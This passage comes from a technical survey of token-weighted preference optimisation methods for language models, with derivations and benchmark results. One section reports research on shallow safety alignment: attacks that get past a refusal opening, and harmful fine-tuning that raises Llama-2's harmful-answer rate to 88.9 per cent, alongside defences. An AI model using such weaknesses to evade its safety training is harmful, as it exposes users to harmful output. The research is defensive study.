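The D²PO experiments also included values of γ slightly above 1, which favour later tokens, and these did worse than DPO on both benchmarks. But a γ above 1 also gives longer responses much more total weight. At a γ of 1.01, the total is about 170 for a response of 100 tokens and about 1,880 for one of 300 tokens, which is eleven times as much. A fairer test would apply D²PO's weights in reverse order within each response, leaving the totals unchanged.

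The shape of the decay also mattered. With Gemma and the new responses, counting only an opening portion of each response scored 54.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and a linear decay scored 54.5, both only slightly above DPO's 53.4. A power-law decay, which drops quickly at first and then flattens out, scored 57.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 71.2 on Arena-Hard, where exponential decay scored 66.4. Later tokens therefore seem worth keeping in the loss, and the best shape depends on the benchmark.

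### Early changes as a weakness in safety training

Concentrating changes in the first tokens can also be a defect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models at every token position in each answer. The divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later.

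The chat models nearly always refuse with the same few words. Llama-2's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of cases. When Qi and colleagues started the base Llama-2 model's answers with a refusal phrase, it usually went on to refuse, and the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 per cent to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making such openings more likely.

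Reinforcement learning then provides little training signal beyond the opening, because a model that reliably refuses at the first word rarely produces the middle of a harmful answer, where it could be penalised. When an attack got past the opening and enough of a harmful answer was already in place, the chat models continued it more than half the time.

Qi and colleagues responded by training the model more on later token positions. They fine-tuned Llama-2's chat version on 256 safety examples, many of which begin harmfully and then return to a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. The share of harmful continuations fell from 42–57 per cent to 3–5 per cent. The model's win rate on ordinary requests fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

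*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the suppression of unsafe text under ordinary DPO weakened after the opening, whereas a staged curriculum sustained it. Across 200 rejected responses, the curriculum raised average suppression between token positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. The models trained with it also resisted attacks on the opening better. The early peak is therefore at least partly due to how the model was trained.

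### Protecting the first tokens from change

Later fine-tuning can undo safety training, and here too the first tokens change most. Qi and colleagues designed an objective that holds them in place. It applies to fine-tuning on example answers, without preference pairs, and has a separate coefficient for each position:

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma(\beta_t\ell_t)\right]$$

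Here $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio of the token's probability under the model to its probability under the safety-trained starting point. The gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient with each token's term multiplied by $2\sigma(-\beta_t\ell_t)$. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the model makes the token more likely. The table shows its value at $\ell_t = 2$, when the token is about seven times as likely as it was at the start.

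| Position | $\beta_t$ | Factor at a log-ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Second to fifth | 2 | 0.04 |
| Sixth onwards | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama-2 chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88.9 per cent, while the constrained objective raised it to only 4.6 per cent. The model could still learn most harmless tasks under the constrained objective. It scored 50.1 for summarising dialogues, against 51.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. The gap was larger in school mathematics, where its accuracy was 37.4 per cent, against 41.7 per cent.

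Both this objective and D²PO treat the first tokens as especially important, but D²PO makes the model learn more from them and the constrained objective makes it learn less. A token's weight depends on both its importance and whether the new data deserve more trust than what the model has already learned.

### Methods that favour other positions

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, put the emphasis on the middle. Their method, TI-DPO, combines an importance score for each token with a bell-shaped curve over positions:

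$$P(t)=\exp\left(-\frac12\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2\right),\qquad \mu=\frac{T-1}{2},\quad \sigma=\frac T4$$

In this formula σ is the width of the curve and $T$ is the length of the response. The first and last tokens get about 14 per cent of the value in the middle. Yang and colleagues justify the curve with evidence that language models attend too little to the middle of a text. That may be a good reason to correct the importance scores, which come from the model itself, but it doesn't show which parts of an answer readers value.

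Huang and colleagues' AttentionPO weights each token by the attention it receives when the model compares two responses. In their base model, the first token received 12.55 per cent of the attention on a response. Much of this comes from an attention sink, the tendency of language models to attend heavily to the first tokens whatever they are. Huang and colleagues also found that responses in their data usually begin with stock phrases of little importance. They therefore reset the first token's weight to the average, which is about 0.4 per cent for a typical chosen response.

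For a response of 300 tokens, the rules distribute the total weight as follows.

| Rule | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| D²PO, γ = 0.98 | 2.0% | 0.10% | 0.005% |
| TI-DPO, position curve alone | 0.08% | 0.56% | 0.08% |
| AttentionPO | 0.33% | depends on content | depends on content |

D²PO gives the first token about 26 times the share of the weight that TI-DPO's curve does. At most one of these weightings can be right for the typical response, unless the best position to emphasize depends on the data.

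### Do early changes mean that early tokens matter most?

In theory, a token's log-ratio in an ideal DPO model reflects how much that token raises or lowers the reward the answer is likely to get. If the first word decides between refusing and complying, training should change the model's probabilities most there. The word matters because it commits the answer to one or the other, even if a reader would hardly notice it.

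But averaging log-ratios across responses at each position can exaggerate the role of the opening. Suppose every response has one decisive token with a log-ratio of 2, and all its other tokens have log-ratios of zero. In half the responses the decisive token comes first, and in the other half it is equally likely to be at any of the 299 later positions. The average log-ratio is then 1 at the first position and about 0.003 at each later one. A plot of these averages would show a large peak at the first position, even though half of the decisive tokens come later. D²PO would give those later tokens an average weight of only 0.16.

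Early tokens can also change more because the model is less sure of them. DPO's gradient on a token's logit is five times as large when the token's probability is 0.5 as when it is 0.9, so early tokens would change more even if the preference had nothing to do with the opening.

The peak that Shao and colleagues measured also arose under equal weights. It shows that ordinary DPO already changes the early tokens a great deal, but it doesn't by itself show that they need extra weight. In the safety experiments, the same kind of peak was a reason to train the later tokens more.

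### Importance by task

The case for unequal weights is strongest for factual accuracy, because someone can check which sentences are wrong and equal weights demonstrably promote some false statements. These errors can occur anywhere in a response, but D²PO would give a false date at the 250th token a weight of less than 0.01, while Mask-DPO would treat it like an error in the first sentence. Mathematics may be similar, since a few critical tokens can make a solution go wrong.

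Qi and colleagues' work on refusal phrases is good evidence that, for safety, the opening of an answer has an outsized influence on the rest. It doesn't support a general rule of giving early tokens more weight, because a model that has learned to refuse at the first word may benefit more from training on the tokens that follow.

Evidence about individual tokens is weakest in open-ended chat, because no independent labels show which words made an answer better. D²PO emphasises the opening, TI-DPO's curve emphasises the middle, and AttentionPO removes the extra attention on the first token. All three reportedly outperform DPO, so we evidently can't use higher win rates to determine which view of position is correct.

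## What does a token weight change in the objective?

These methods give more weight to different tokens, but they all apply the weight by multiplying the token's log-ratio. A constant weight scales that token's contribution to the gradient. The equal-weight sum is exact only because certain terms cancel, which requires equal coefficients, so it is less obvious what the weighted margin measures.

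### The value terms that remain

For an ideal DPO model, Rafailov and colleagues showed that β times a token's log-ratio equals its reward plus the change in value, $r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$. Multiplying each term by a weight $w_t$ and adding up gives

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}w_t\,\ell_t=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}w_t\,r_t\;-\;w_1V_1\;+\;\sum_{t=2}^{|y|}(w_{t-1}-w_t)\,V_t$$

When the weights are equal, the last sum is zero and only the value of the prompt remains. Otherwise, a value term remains wherever the weight changes from one token to the next. These terms depend on the text of each response, so they don't cancel in the margin.

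The leftover terms can reverse a correct ranking. Suppose β is 1, the prompt has a value of 1, the reward comes at the end, and both responses have two tokens with weights of 1.8 and 0.2. The chosen response starts badly and recovers, while the rejected one starts well and ends as expected.

| | Value after first token | Final reward | Log-ratios | Score, equal weights | Score, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
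| Chosen | 0 | 3 | −1, +3 | 2 | −1.2 |
| Rejected | 2 | 2 | +1, 0 | 1 | +1.8 |

With equal weights, the margin is 1, which matches the difference in reward. With the unequal weights, it is −3, so the weighted loss would penalize this ideal model and train it away from the optimum.

The reward has no fixed location among the tokens, so a weight doesn't simply multiply the reward of an important token. In the example about Australia's capital, giving the city a weight of 2 and every other token a weight of 1 raises the score of the correct response from 0.38 to 0.76. The score is 0.76 whether the end marker or the word "Canberra" receives the reward of 1. In the first case, the weighted reward is 1 and the leftover terms add up to −0.24. In the second, the weighted reward is 2 and the leftover terms add up to −1.24.

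With token weights, an opening shared by both responses cancels only if its weights match. If an opening token has a weight of 0.6 in the chosen response and 0.9 in the rejected one, training on the pair lowers that token's log-probability with 0.3 times the usual strength, although the label contains no information about it. Dutulescu and colleagues keep every chosen weight at 1 and give rejected tokens weights between about 0.27 and 0.73, so their loss raises the log-probability of shared openings.

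### Weights that depend only on the preceding text

The leftover terms appear when the KL penalty has the same β everywhere and only the loss has weights. They disappear if the penalty has the weights too. Let the penalty on token $t$ be $\beta w_t$, and let $w_t$ be positive and depend only on the prompt and the text before that token. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues then works with $\beta w_t$ in place of β at every step. With $V'_t$ for the values under the new penalty,

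$$\beta w_t\,\ell_t=r_t+V'_{t+1}-V'_t\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}w_t\,\ell_t=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}r_t-V'_1$$

All the intermediate values cancel again, so the margin equals the difference in total unweighted reward. A token's weight sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model at that token. It doesn't change how much people care about what is written there.

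Most weighting rules don't meet the condition on $w_t$.

| Method | What the weight depends on | Known before the token? |
|---|---|---|
| D²PO | position | yes |
| LD-DPO | position and the other response's length | no |
| DPO-BMC | the token itself and the other response | no |
| OTPO | all tokens of both responses | no |
| AttentionPO | all tokens of both responses | no |

D²PO's loss is therefore exact for an objective that penalizes changes to a token less the later it appears in the response. This seems at odds with D²PO's purpose of learning more from early tokens.

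Dutulescu and colleagues identify the same obstacle in their own method, GAW-PO. A token's coefficient isn't a consistent function of the preceding text, even though a weight on a rejected token looks like a token-specific penalty. After the same opening, a token may have a coefficient of β in the chosen response and β/2 in the rejected one. They therefore call the loss a "contrastive surrogate" and don't claim that it solves a KL-constrained problem exactly.

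### The near-optimal policy of TwDPO

Huang and colleagues attempt a derivation for arbitrary weights. They call the resulting loss TwDPO, and AttentionPO is the version that takes its weights from attention. They put the weights in the KL penalty and define a weighted log-probability,

$$\log\tilde\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}w_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}w_t=|y|$$

They then follow DPO's original derivation with $\tilde\pi$ in place of π and arrive at a margin made of weighted log-ratios.

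However, $\tilde\pi$ isn't a probability distribution. Suppose the first token has two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second has two options with probabilities of 0.5 each. With weights of 1.8 and 0.2, the weighted probabilities of the four possible responses add up to about 1.47. Dividing by this total makes them add up to 1, but DPO's proof still doesn't apply. That proof writes the objective as a KL divergence between the model and the ideal one, which is smallest when the two are equal. TwDPO samples responses from π but uses $\tilde\pi$ in the logarithm, so its objective isn't a KL divergence.

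Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and call their solution "near-optimal". They bound its distance from the true optimum in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of responses. If the models' responses have the same average length $L$, the bound simplifies to

$$\text{distance}\le 2\sqrt{\delta\,C\,L}$$

where δ is the largest deviation of any weight from 1 and $C$ is the largest absolute log-ratio of any token. The bound shrinks to zero as the weights approach equality, but AttentionPO's weights are far from equal. In the data for their base model, the heaviest token of a chosen response receives 12.4 per cent of the attention on average, which for a response of 269 tokens is a weight of about 33. With δ at 32 and $L$ at 269, the bound exceeds 1 unless every log-ratio stays below about 0.00003. Total variation can never exceed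 1, so the bound gives no information about a model that has learned anything noticeable.

### Constants that differ between responses

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, start from a separate penalty $\beta_t$ for each token and solve for the best choice at each position on its own. This gives

$$r_t=\beta_t\,\ell_t+\beta_t\log Z_t$$

where $Z_t$ normalises the probabilities at that position. It depends on the preceding text, so after the responses diverge, their constants differ and don't cancel. Zhao and colleagues say so in a footnote and present their loss as an approximation. They add that the leftover can't grow through a uniform rescaling of the weights, because they keep the weights bounded and their average at 1. That limits the error without showing that it is small.

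The constants remain partly because each position is solved without regard to future reward. If future reward is included, $\beta_t\log Z_t$ becomes the value of the text so far and cancels with the neighbouring term, provided the penalty depends only on the preceding text. Se-DPO's weights also depend on the token itself and on the other weights in the response, so the exact result still wouldn't apply.

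*TGDPO* (2025) drops the constants for a different reason. It takes token rewards from an existing model, so its constants don't depend on the model being trained. For a single pair, adding a constant to the margin changes the size of the update but not its direction, so it changes how much that pair influences training relative to the others. Park and colleagues' length penalty was also a constant of this kind, and it strongly affected the length of the trained model's answers.

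*TokenRatio* (2026) keeps the leftover terms and turns them into weights. It compares the next tokens of the two responses position by position, and in one version multiplies each comparison by the ratio of the rejected text's normalising constant to the chosen text's. If the chosen text is already much better before the token, the weight falls below 1, so the token doesn't get credit for the earlier advantage. A second version uses KL divergences between the reference model and the optimal one. Neither quantity is known exactly during training, so the method has to estimate a term that other methods ignore.

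### What TDPO adds

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) calculates the constant at each position from the model's own probabilities. Its method, TDPO, scores each token by its advantage over the reference model's average choice. These advantages must average to zero under the reference model, and this requirement determines the constant. Without a discount on later tokens, the margin is

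$$m_{\text{TDPO}}=m+\beta(K_w-K_l),\qquad K=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $m$ is DPO's margin. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, and the KL divergence is 0.22. With β = 1, adding it to both gives advantages of +0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero.

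Every log-ratio in TDPO's margin has a coefficient of one, as Dutulescu and colleagues point out, although TDPO is often listed as a token-weighting method. The term TDPO adds depends on the text before each token and doesn't identify which token made an answer better or worse. Wang and colleagues describe its purpose as finer control over diversity.

The results give little reason to prefer TDPO to DPO for general chat. *TGDPO* reports scores for TDPO that are very close to DPO's. Huang and colleagues found that TDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 37.7 per cent on AlpacaEval with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 49.0 per cent for DPO. However, they had to choose new settings because TDPO was designed for other tasks and data.

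### Does a large weight restrain a token or free it?

TwDPO and Se-DPO both multiply β times a log-ratio by a weight that averages 1 within each response, but their papers give opposite explanations of a large weight. Huang and colleagues describe it as a tighter constraint. They reason that important tokens dominate the reward, so the model has the strongest incentive to over-optimise them, and a stricter penalty limits this. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a looser constraint that lets the model move further where the preference signal is strong.

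Part of the disagreement seems to come from a step in Se-DPO's derivation. Zhao and colleagues define the weight as $c_t=\beta/\beta_t$, so a smaller penalty means a larger weight. Substituting their formula for the reward into the margin, without the normalising constants, appears to give the first of these sums, but the published loss uses the second:

$$\text{substitution: }\sum_t\beta_t\,\ell_t=\sum_t\frac{\beta}{c_t}\,\ell_t\qquad\qquad\text{published loss: }\sum_t c_t\,\beta\,\ell_t$$

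If β is 0.1 and $\beta_t$ is 0.05, the weight $c_t$ is 2. Direct substitution gives the log-ratio a coefficient of 0.05, but its coefficient in the loss is 0.2. This is an interpretation of the published equations, and Zhao and colleagues have not made such a correction. If it is right, their training loss corresponds to a tighter penalty on heavily weighted tokens, as in TwDPO. The training procedure is unaffected.

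Zhao and colleagues also give a statistical argument for their weights that doesn't rely on the penalty. They treat each token's implicit reward as a noisy estimate of its true reward $r_t^*$, with variance $\sigma_t^2$. If the noise is independent across tokens, the variance of the margin for a fixed $\sum_t c_t|r_t^*|$ is minimised when the weights $c_t$ are proportional to $|r_t^*|/\sigma_t^2$. In the earlier example with five decisive tokens among 300, this rule gives all the weight to the five. Because the rule uses absolute values, it counts a bad token in the chosen response as useful signal even though that token's true reward is negative.

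A heavily weighted token can have both a tighter penalty and a larger gradient, although the two seem to conflict. Consider a two-token response with β = 0.1, weights of 1.8 and 0.2, and log-ratios that training can change freely. Gradient training starts with both log-ratios at zero and continues until the implicit reward is 2. The penalty calculation instead fixes a reward of 1 for each token, ignores the normalising constants and solves $\beta w_t\ell_t=1$.

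| | Log-ratio, weight 1.8 | Log-ratio, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient training | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| Penalty with fixed rewards | 5.6 | 50 |
| Either method, both weights at 1 | 10 | 10 |

Both weighted solutions have an implicit reward of 2. The loss depends only on the total $0.18\,\ell_1+0.02\,\ell_2$, which many pairs of log-ratios can produce. Gradient training changes each log-ratio in proportion to its weight, so the first changes nine times as much as the second. The penalty calculation assigns both tokens the same reward in advance, so a token with a small weight needs a very large log-ratio to produce its share.

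In the model produced by gradient training, the first token supplies about 1.98 of the implicit reward and the second about 0.02. The unrounded ratio is 81 to 1, the square of the ratio of their weights. A larger weight increases the penalty on each unit of change, but training also assigns far more reward to the heavily weighted token, and this second effect is stronger.

The contrast is clearest when a token's weight is zero. Under the penalty reading, the model can change that token's probability without penalty, but in training the token gets no gradient from the pair, so its probability changes only if updates to other tokens happen to change it.

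The effect of a token weight also depends on how much information the data contain. Suppose two responses differ in one token, the true difference in reward is 1, and many people compare them, so that 73 per cent prefer the better response. With β = 0.1, training converges to a difference of 10 between the two log-ratios if the token's weight is 1, and 5 if it is 2. The larger weight makes the early updates stronger but reduces the final difference. Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both train for a single epoch on pairs with one label each, so their training is probably closer to the gradient calculation than to this endpoint.

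A real model can't set each token's log-ratio freely. A log-ratio of 50 would require a token to become about $5\times10^{21}$ times as likely, and tokens share the model's parameters. If the weight depends on the model being trained, its derivative may add another term to the update. Dutulescu and colleagues avoid this by treating their weights as constants.

### Why the total weight has to be fixed

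When training can adjust the weights, it can lower the loss without changing any token probabilities. Multiplying all the weights in a pair by the same number multiplies the margin by that number.

| Margin with original weights | Loss, weights × 0 | Loss, weights × 1 | Loss, weights × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.693 | 2.127 | 4.018 |

Zhao and colleagues normalise their weights because they worry that the network producing them could shrink them all towards zero and "trivially reduce the DPO loss". Shrinking the weights would lower the loss only on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. On pairs it ranks correctly, the network could lower the loss by making the weights larger, and neither change would mean that the model had learned to write better answers.

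Doubling every token weight has exactly the same effect as doubling β, so the scale of the weights matters even when they are computed before training and can't be adjusted to lower the loss. When Huang and colleagues removed the factor that makes the total weight equal to the response's length, they raised β from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate. Chosen responses in that dataset average 357 tokens, so the average coefficient per token went from 0.005 to about 0.0056. If they had left β at 0.005, the comparison would mostly have tested a drastic change in regularisation.

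A learned weighting rule can still lower the loss by favouring certain tokens when each response's total weight is fixed. In the first worked example of DPO, moving each response's total weight of 3 onto its most favourable token (log-ratio +0.4 in the preferred response, −0.6 in the rejected one) raises the margin from 0.08 to 0.30 and lowers the loss from 0.654 to 0.554. Se-DPO makes it harder for its network to favour such tokens by giving it the size of each implicit reward but not the sign.

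Uneven weights also speed up learning at the same total. If log-ratios moved independently, the first update would change a response's implicit reward in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 3.28 for weights of 1.8 and 0.2, compared with 2 for equal weights. AttentionPO's weights are much more uneven. Their standard deviation in the base model's chosen responses, multiplied by the average length, is about 4.8, which puts the average squared weight near 24. This figure is rough because it combines averages across responses, but it suggests that AttentionPO and DPO can have updates of very different strength even with the same β and total weight. Shuffling the weights within each response would keep the total and the sum of squares fixed, so any difference between training with shuffled and original weights would depend on which tokens received which weights.

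## How are weights estimated with a second model?

Unequal weights only help if they land on the right tokens, and marking those tokens by hand is expensive. Several methods take the weights from a second language model instead. They compare the probability it gives each token with the probability from a baseline, and treat the difference as a measure of importance:

$$d_t=\log\pi^+(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi^-(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

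Here $\pi^+$ is a model that tends to produce good responses, and $\pi^-$ is either a neutral baseline or a model that tends to produce bad ones. If $\pi^+$ gives the word "unethical" a probability of 0.3 and $\pi^-$ gives it 0.1, $d_t$ is 1.1. When $\pi^+$ is a finished DPO model and $\pi^-$ is its reference model, $d_t$ is the DPO model's log-ratio.

### Equal token rewards as an ideal

*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO would need no token weights if its data were ideal. In such data, all tokens in chosen responses have the same expected reward, and all tokens in rejected responses share a lower one.

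They support this with a theorem about label noise, which they define as the probability that the chosen response has a lower average token reward than the rejected one. Suppose both responses have $n$ tokens, every token's reward lies in a range of width $c$, and the expected averages differ by Δ in favour of the chosen response. The bound then simplifies to

$$P(\text{noise})\le e^{-n\Delta^2/c^2}$$

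With 100 tokens, a range of 4 and a gap of 0.5 in average reward, the noise is at most 21 per cent. Halving the range or doubling the gap lowers this limit to 0.2 per cent. The main text of the paper wrongly states that a larger gap means more noise, but the appendix states the effect correctly.

The theorem gives little support to the ideal of equal rewards. It sets only an upper limit on noise, so a wide range of rewards allows for noise but doesn't prove there is any. The inequality behind it also requires the token rewards to be independent, which is doubtful in text. Most importantly, the theorem is about random variation in each token's reward, not differences between tokens. If five tokens always have a reward of 10 and the other 95 always have a reward of 0, the rewards are very unequal but not random, so they can't produce a wrong ranking.

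### From rewards to clamped weights

Real data don't have equal expected rewards, so Liu and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. They look for the distribution closest to the real data that has the required expected reward at every point in the text. Its probability for each next token is the real one divided by

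$$w_t=k\,e^{\mu r_t}$$

where $r_t$ is the token's reward, and $k$ and μ depend on the preceding text. In the training objective, this correction divides each token's reward by $w_t$. Dividing the reward has the same effect on the best model as multiplying the KL penalty by $w_t$, so the log-ratio in the final loss has the coefficient $\beta w_t$. As in TwDPO, a heavy weight formally means a stricter penalty.

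In practice, Liu and colleagues depart from this derivation by using the same $k$ and μ everywhere, so the adjusted data no longer have one expected reward at every point. The derivation also treats $w_t$ as independent of the token the model picks, although the formula for $w_t$ depends on that token's reward.

They set μ to +1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. This can give the adjusted chosen data a lower expected reward than the adjusted rejected data, although the theory requires the opposite. Suppose two next tokens are equally common in the data, with rewards of +1 and −1. In the adjusted chosen data, the better token would have a probability of only 12 per cent, and the expected reward would fall from 0 to −0.76. In the adjusted rejected data, the expected reward for the same two tokens would rise to +0.76. The theory therefore motivates the weights only loosely, and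 the case for them rests on the experiments.

To estimate the reward, TIS-DPO uses $d_t$ and clamps it between −0.5 and 1.5, meaning that it replaces any value outside this range with the nearest limit. With $k=1$, the weights are:

| $d_t$ | Weight in the chosen response | Weight in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 or lower | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| +1.5 or higher | 4.48 | 0.22 |

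The clamp prevents single tokens from dominating the sum. When Liu and colleagues widened it to between −4 and 8, a token could have a weight of nearly 3,000, and the share of safe responses in their main test fell from 96.7 to 91.8 per cent.

TIS-DPO lets the total weight vary between responses. If $d_t$ were +0.5 at every token, a chosen response of 100 tokens would have a total weight of 165, and a rejected response of the same length would have 61. Some of the method's benefit could therefore come from a lighter overall penalty on rejected responses. The loss also includes a weighted version of TDPO's KL terms, but removing them lowered the share of safe responses only to 95.3 per cent.

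### Three ways to build the contrasting models

Liu and colleagues tried three sources for $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$.

- **Prompts:** The same model reads each response under two opposite instructions, such as to be a harmless assistant or a harmful one. This requires no training.
- **Fine-tuning:** One copy of the model learns to imitate the chosen responses, and another learns to imitate the rejected ones.
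- **DPO:** One copy trains on the preference pairs as they are, and another trains on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B were trained on two preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's dialogue data. The trained models then answered harmful requests, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers it classified as safe.

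| Training | LLaMA2, PKU | LLaMA2, Anthropic | Mistral, PKU | Mistral, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 63.3 |
| Best other baseline | 79.8 | 71.2 | 85.5 | 65.8 |
| TIS-DPO, prompts | 75.9 | 55.9 | 80.1 | 61.8 |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuning | 89.6 | 81.4 | 93.6 | 81.4 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO | 96.7 | 92.6 | 98.7 | 92.6 |

Trained contrasting models produce much larger gains than token weighting usually does. The LLaMA2 model trained on the PKU data scored 74.9 with equal weights, close to DPO's score, and only 21 with random weights.

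Some of the published numbers need checking. The text reports improvements of 26.1 and 20.0 per cent over the best earlier method, but in the table the leads for LLaMA2 are 16.9 and 21.4 points. The prompt-based LLaMA2 models also have exactly the same safety, harmlessness, helpfulness and MT-Bench scores as TDPO on both datasets, which suggests a copying error.

Helpfulness changed much less. On a separate reward model's scale, the DPO-based version gained 0.1 points over DPO on the PKU data with either model, and 0.8 and 0.5 points on Anthropic's data. GPT-4 preferred its answers to DPO's 79 to 85 per cent of the time, but GPT-4 was told to pick the more "helpful and safe" response, so those win rates also reflect safety.

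The prompt-based version worked better on text that the model had written itself. When Liu and colleagues had LLaMA2 generate new pairs under contrasting instructions, DPO produced 49.8 per cent safe responses, the prompt-based version 68.3 per cent and the DPO-based version 81.3 per cent. They attribute the weaker results on the original datasets to a mismatch between the responses in those datasets and the model's own style.

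Safety may be an unusually easy case, because harmful and harmless answers often differ in obvious words. On UltraFeedback, which covers a wider range of tasks, the DPO-based version gave Llama-3-8B an MT-Bench score of 7.3, compared with 6.6 for DPO, and won 69.2 per cent of comparisons with DPO.

For summarisation, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset, and both trained versions of TIS-DPO had higher win rates than the baselines at every sampling temperature shown. During training, the implicit reward of the chosen responses fell under DPO but rose under TIS-DPO. The rise doesn't prove that TIS-DPO avoids likelihood displacement, because its reward is a weighted sum. If two tokens have weights of 4 and 0.6 and log-ratios of +0.1 and −0.3, the weighted sum is +0.22, but the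 unweighted sum is −0.2, so the response has become less likely.

### Training on a fraction of the tokens

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, use the second model to discard tokens altogether. They asked GPT-4 to assign rewards to the tokens in 1,000 samples and found that about 36 per cent of the tokens in the chosen UltraFeedback responses accounted for 80 per cent of the total reward. Their method, SePO, tries to find such tokens without GPT-4.

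SePO first trains a small "oracle" model with ordinary DPO and scores each token by the oracle's log-ratio to its own starting point. It keeps the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest scores in each chosen response and the 30 per cent with the lowest scores in each rejected one. With $S_w$ and $S_l$ for the selected tokens, the margin for the larger model is

$$m_{\text{SePO}}=\frac{\gamma}{|S_w|}\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\pi_\theta(y^w_t\mid x,y^w_{<t})-\frac{\gamma}{|S_l|}\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\pi_\theta(y^l_t\mid x,y^l_{<t})$$

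where γ scales the result. In a response of 300 tokens, 90 have a weight of 1/90 and the rest have zero. Like SimPO, the loss has no reference model and gives every response a total weight of 1, so SimPO is the closest comparison. The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2 with oracles of about 1 billion parameters.

| Model | Start | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
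| TinyLLaMA-1.1B | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 3.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.4 | 7.8 | 13.6 | 14.4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 8.4 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 17.5 |

SePO led on all five models, beating SimPO by 0.8 to 2.5 points. It did less well in mathematics and coding, where it had the best MT-Bench score in only 40 per cent of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suspect that leaving out tokens breaks the chain of reasoning the model is supposed to learn.

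They also varied the fraction of tokens SePO trains on from 10 to 90 per cent, separately for chosen and rejected responses. For LLaMA2-7B, the win rate rose from 8.4 per cent with a tenth of the tokens in both responses to 14.8 per cent with half, then stayed near 14.7 per cent at higher fractions. They conclude that training on 30 per cent of the tokens for TinyLLaMA, and 50 per cent for the two larger LLaMA models, works about as well as training on all of them.

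This is evidence that many tokens are unnecessary, but not that dropping them improves the model. If SePO does as well with 90 per cent of the tokens as with half, token selection can't explain much of its lead over SimPO for LLaMA2-7B.

There is more reason to be selective with rejected tokens than with chosen ones. With TinyLLaMA, using more of the chosen tokens generally helped, but raising the fraction of rejected tokens used from 10 to 90 per cent lowered the win rate at four of the five chosen-token fractions. This fits the concern that DPO penalises correct material in rejected answers.

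### A weak oracle for a stronger model

The oracle can be much smaller than the model being trained. With an oracle of 410 million parameters, about a seventeenth of its own size, Pythia-6.9B reached a win rate of 13.0 per cent, slightly above its result with DPO. Yang and colleagues argue that a weak model is enough because it only has to identify useful tokens, not demonstrate what the stronger model should write.

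A very weak oracle helps little. An oracle with 1.4 billion parameters raised the win rate by a further 1.8 points, but one with 70 million left it at about 5.7 per cent, barely above the starting model's 5.0. The smaller oracles gave most tokens similar scores, so their rankings distinguished important tokens less clearly.

An oracle also needs enough data. An oracle trained on 70 per cent of UltraFeedback gave LLaMA2-7B a win rate of 13.7 per cent. When the oracle was trained on less than 40 per cent, its selections made TinyLLaMA worse than before training. Yang and colleagues prove that an oracle trained on a random subset gives a pessimistic estimate of a response's reward, assuming that the subset gives the right model on average. But SePO uses only the ranking of a response's tokens, which a low estimate for the whole response needn't preserve.

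Token selection may also protect a strong model from weak data. Training LLaMA2-13B on Anthropic's older dialogue data with DPO lowered its length-controlled win rate from 8.4 to 7.4 per cent, while training it on the same data with SePO raised the rate to 8.8 per cent.

### Critical tokens in wrong solutions

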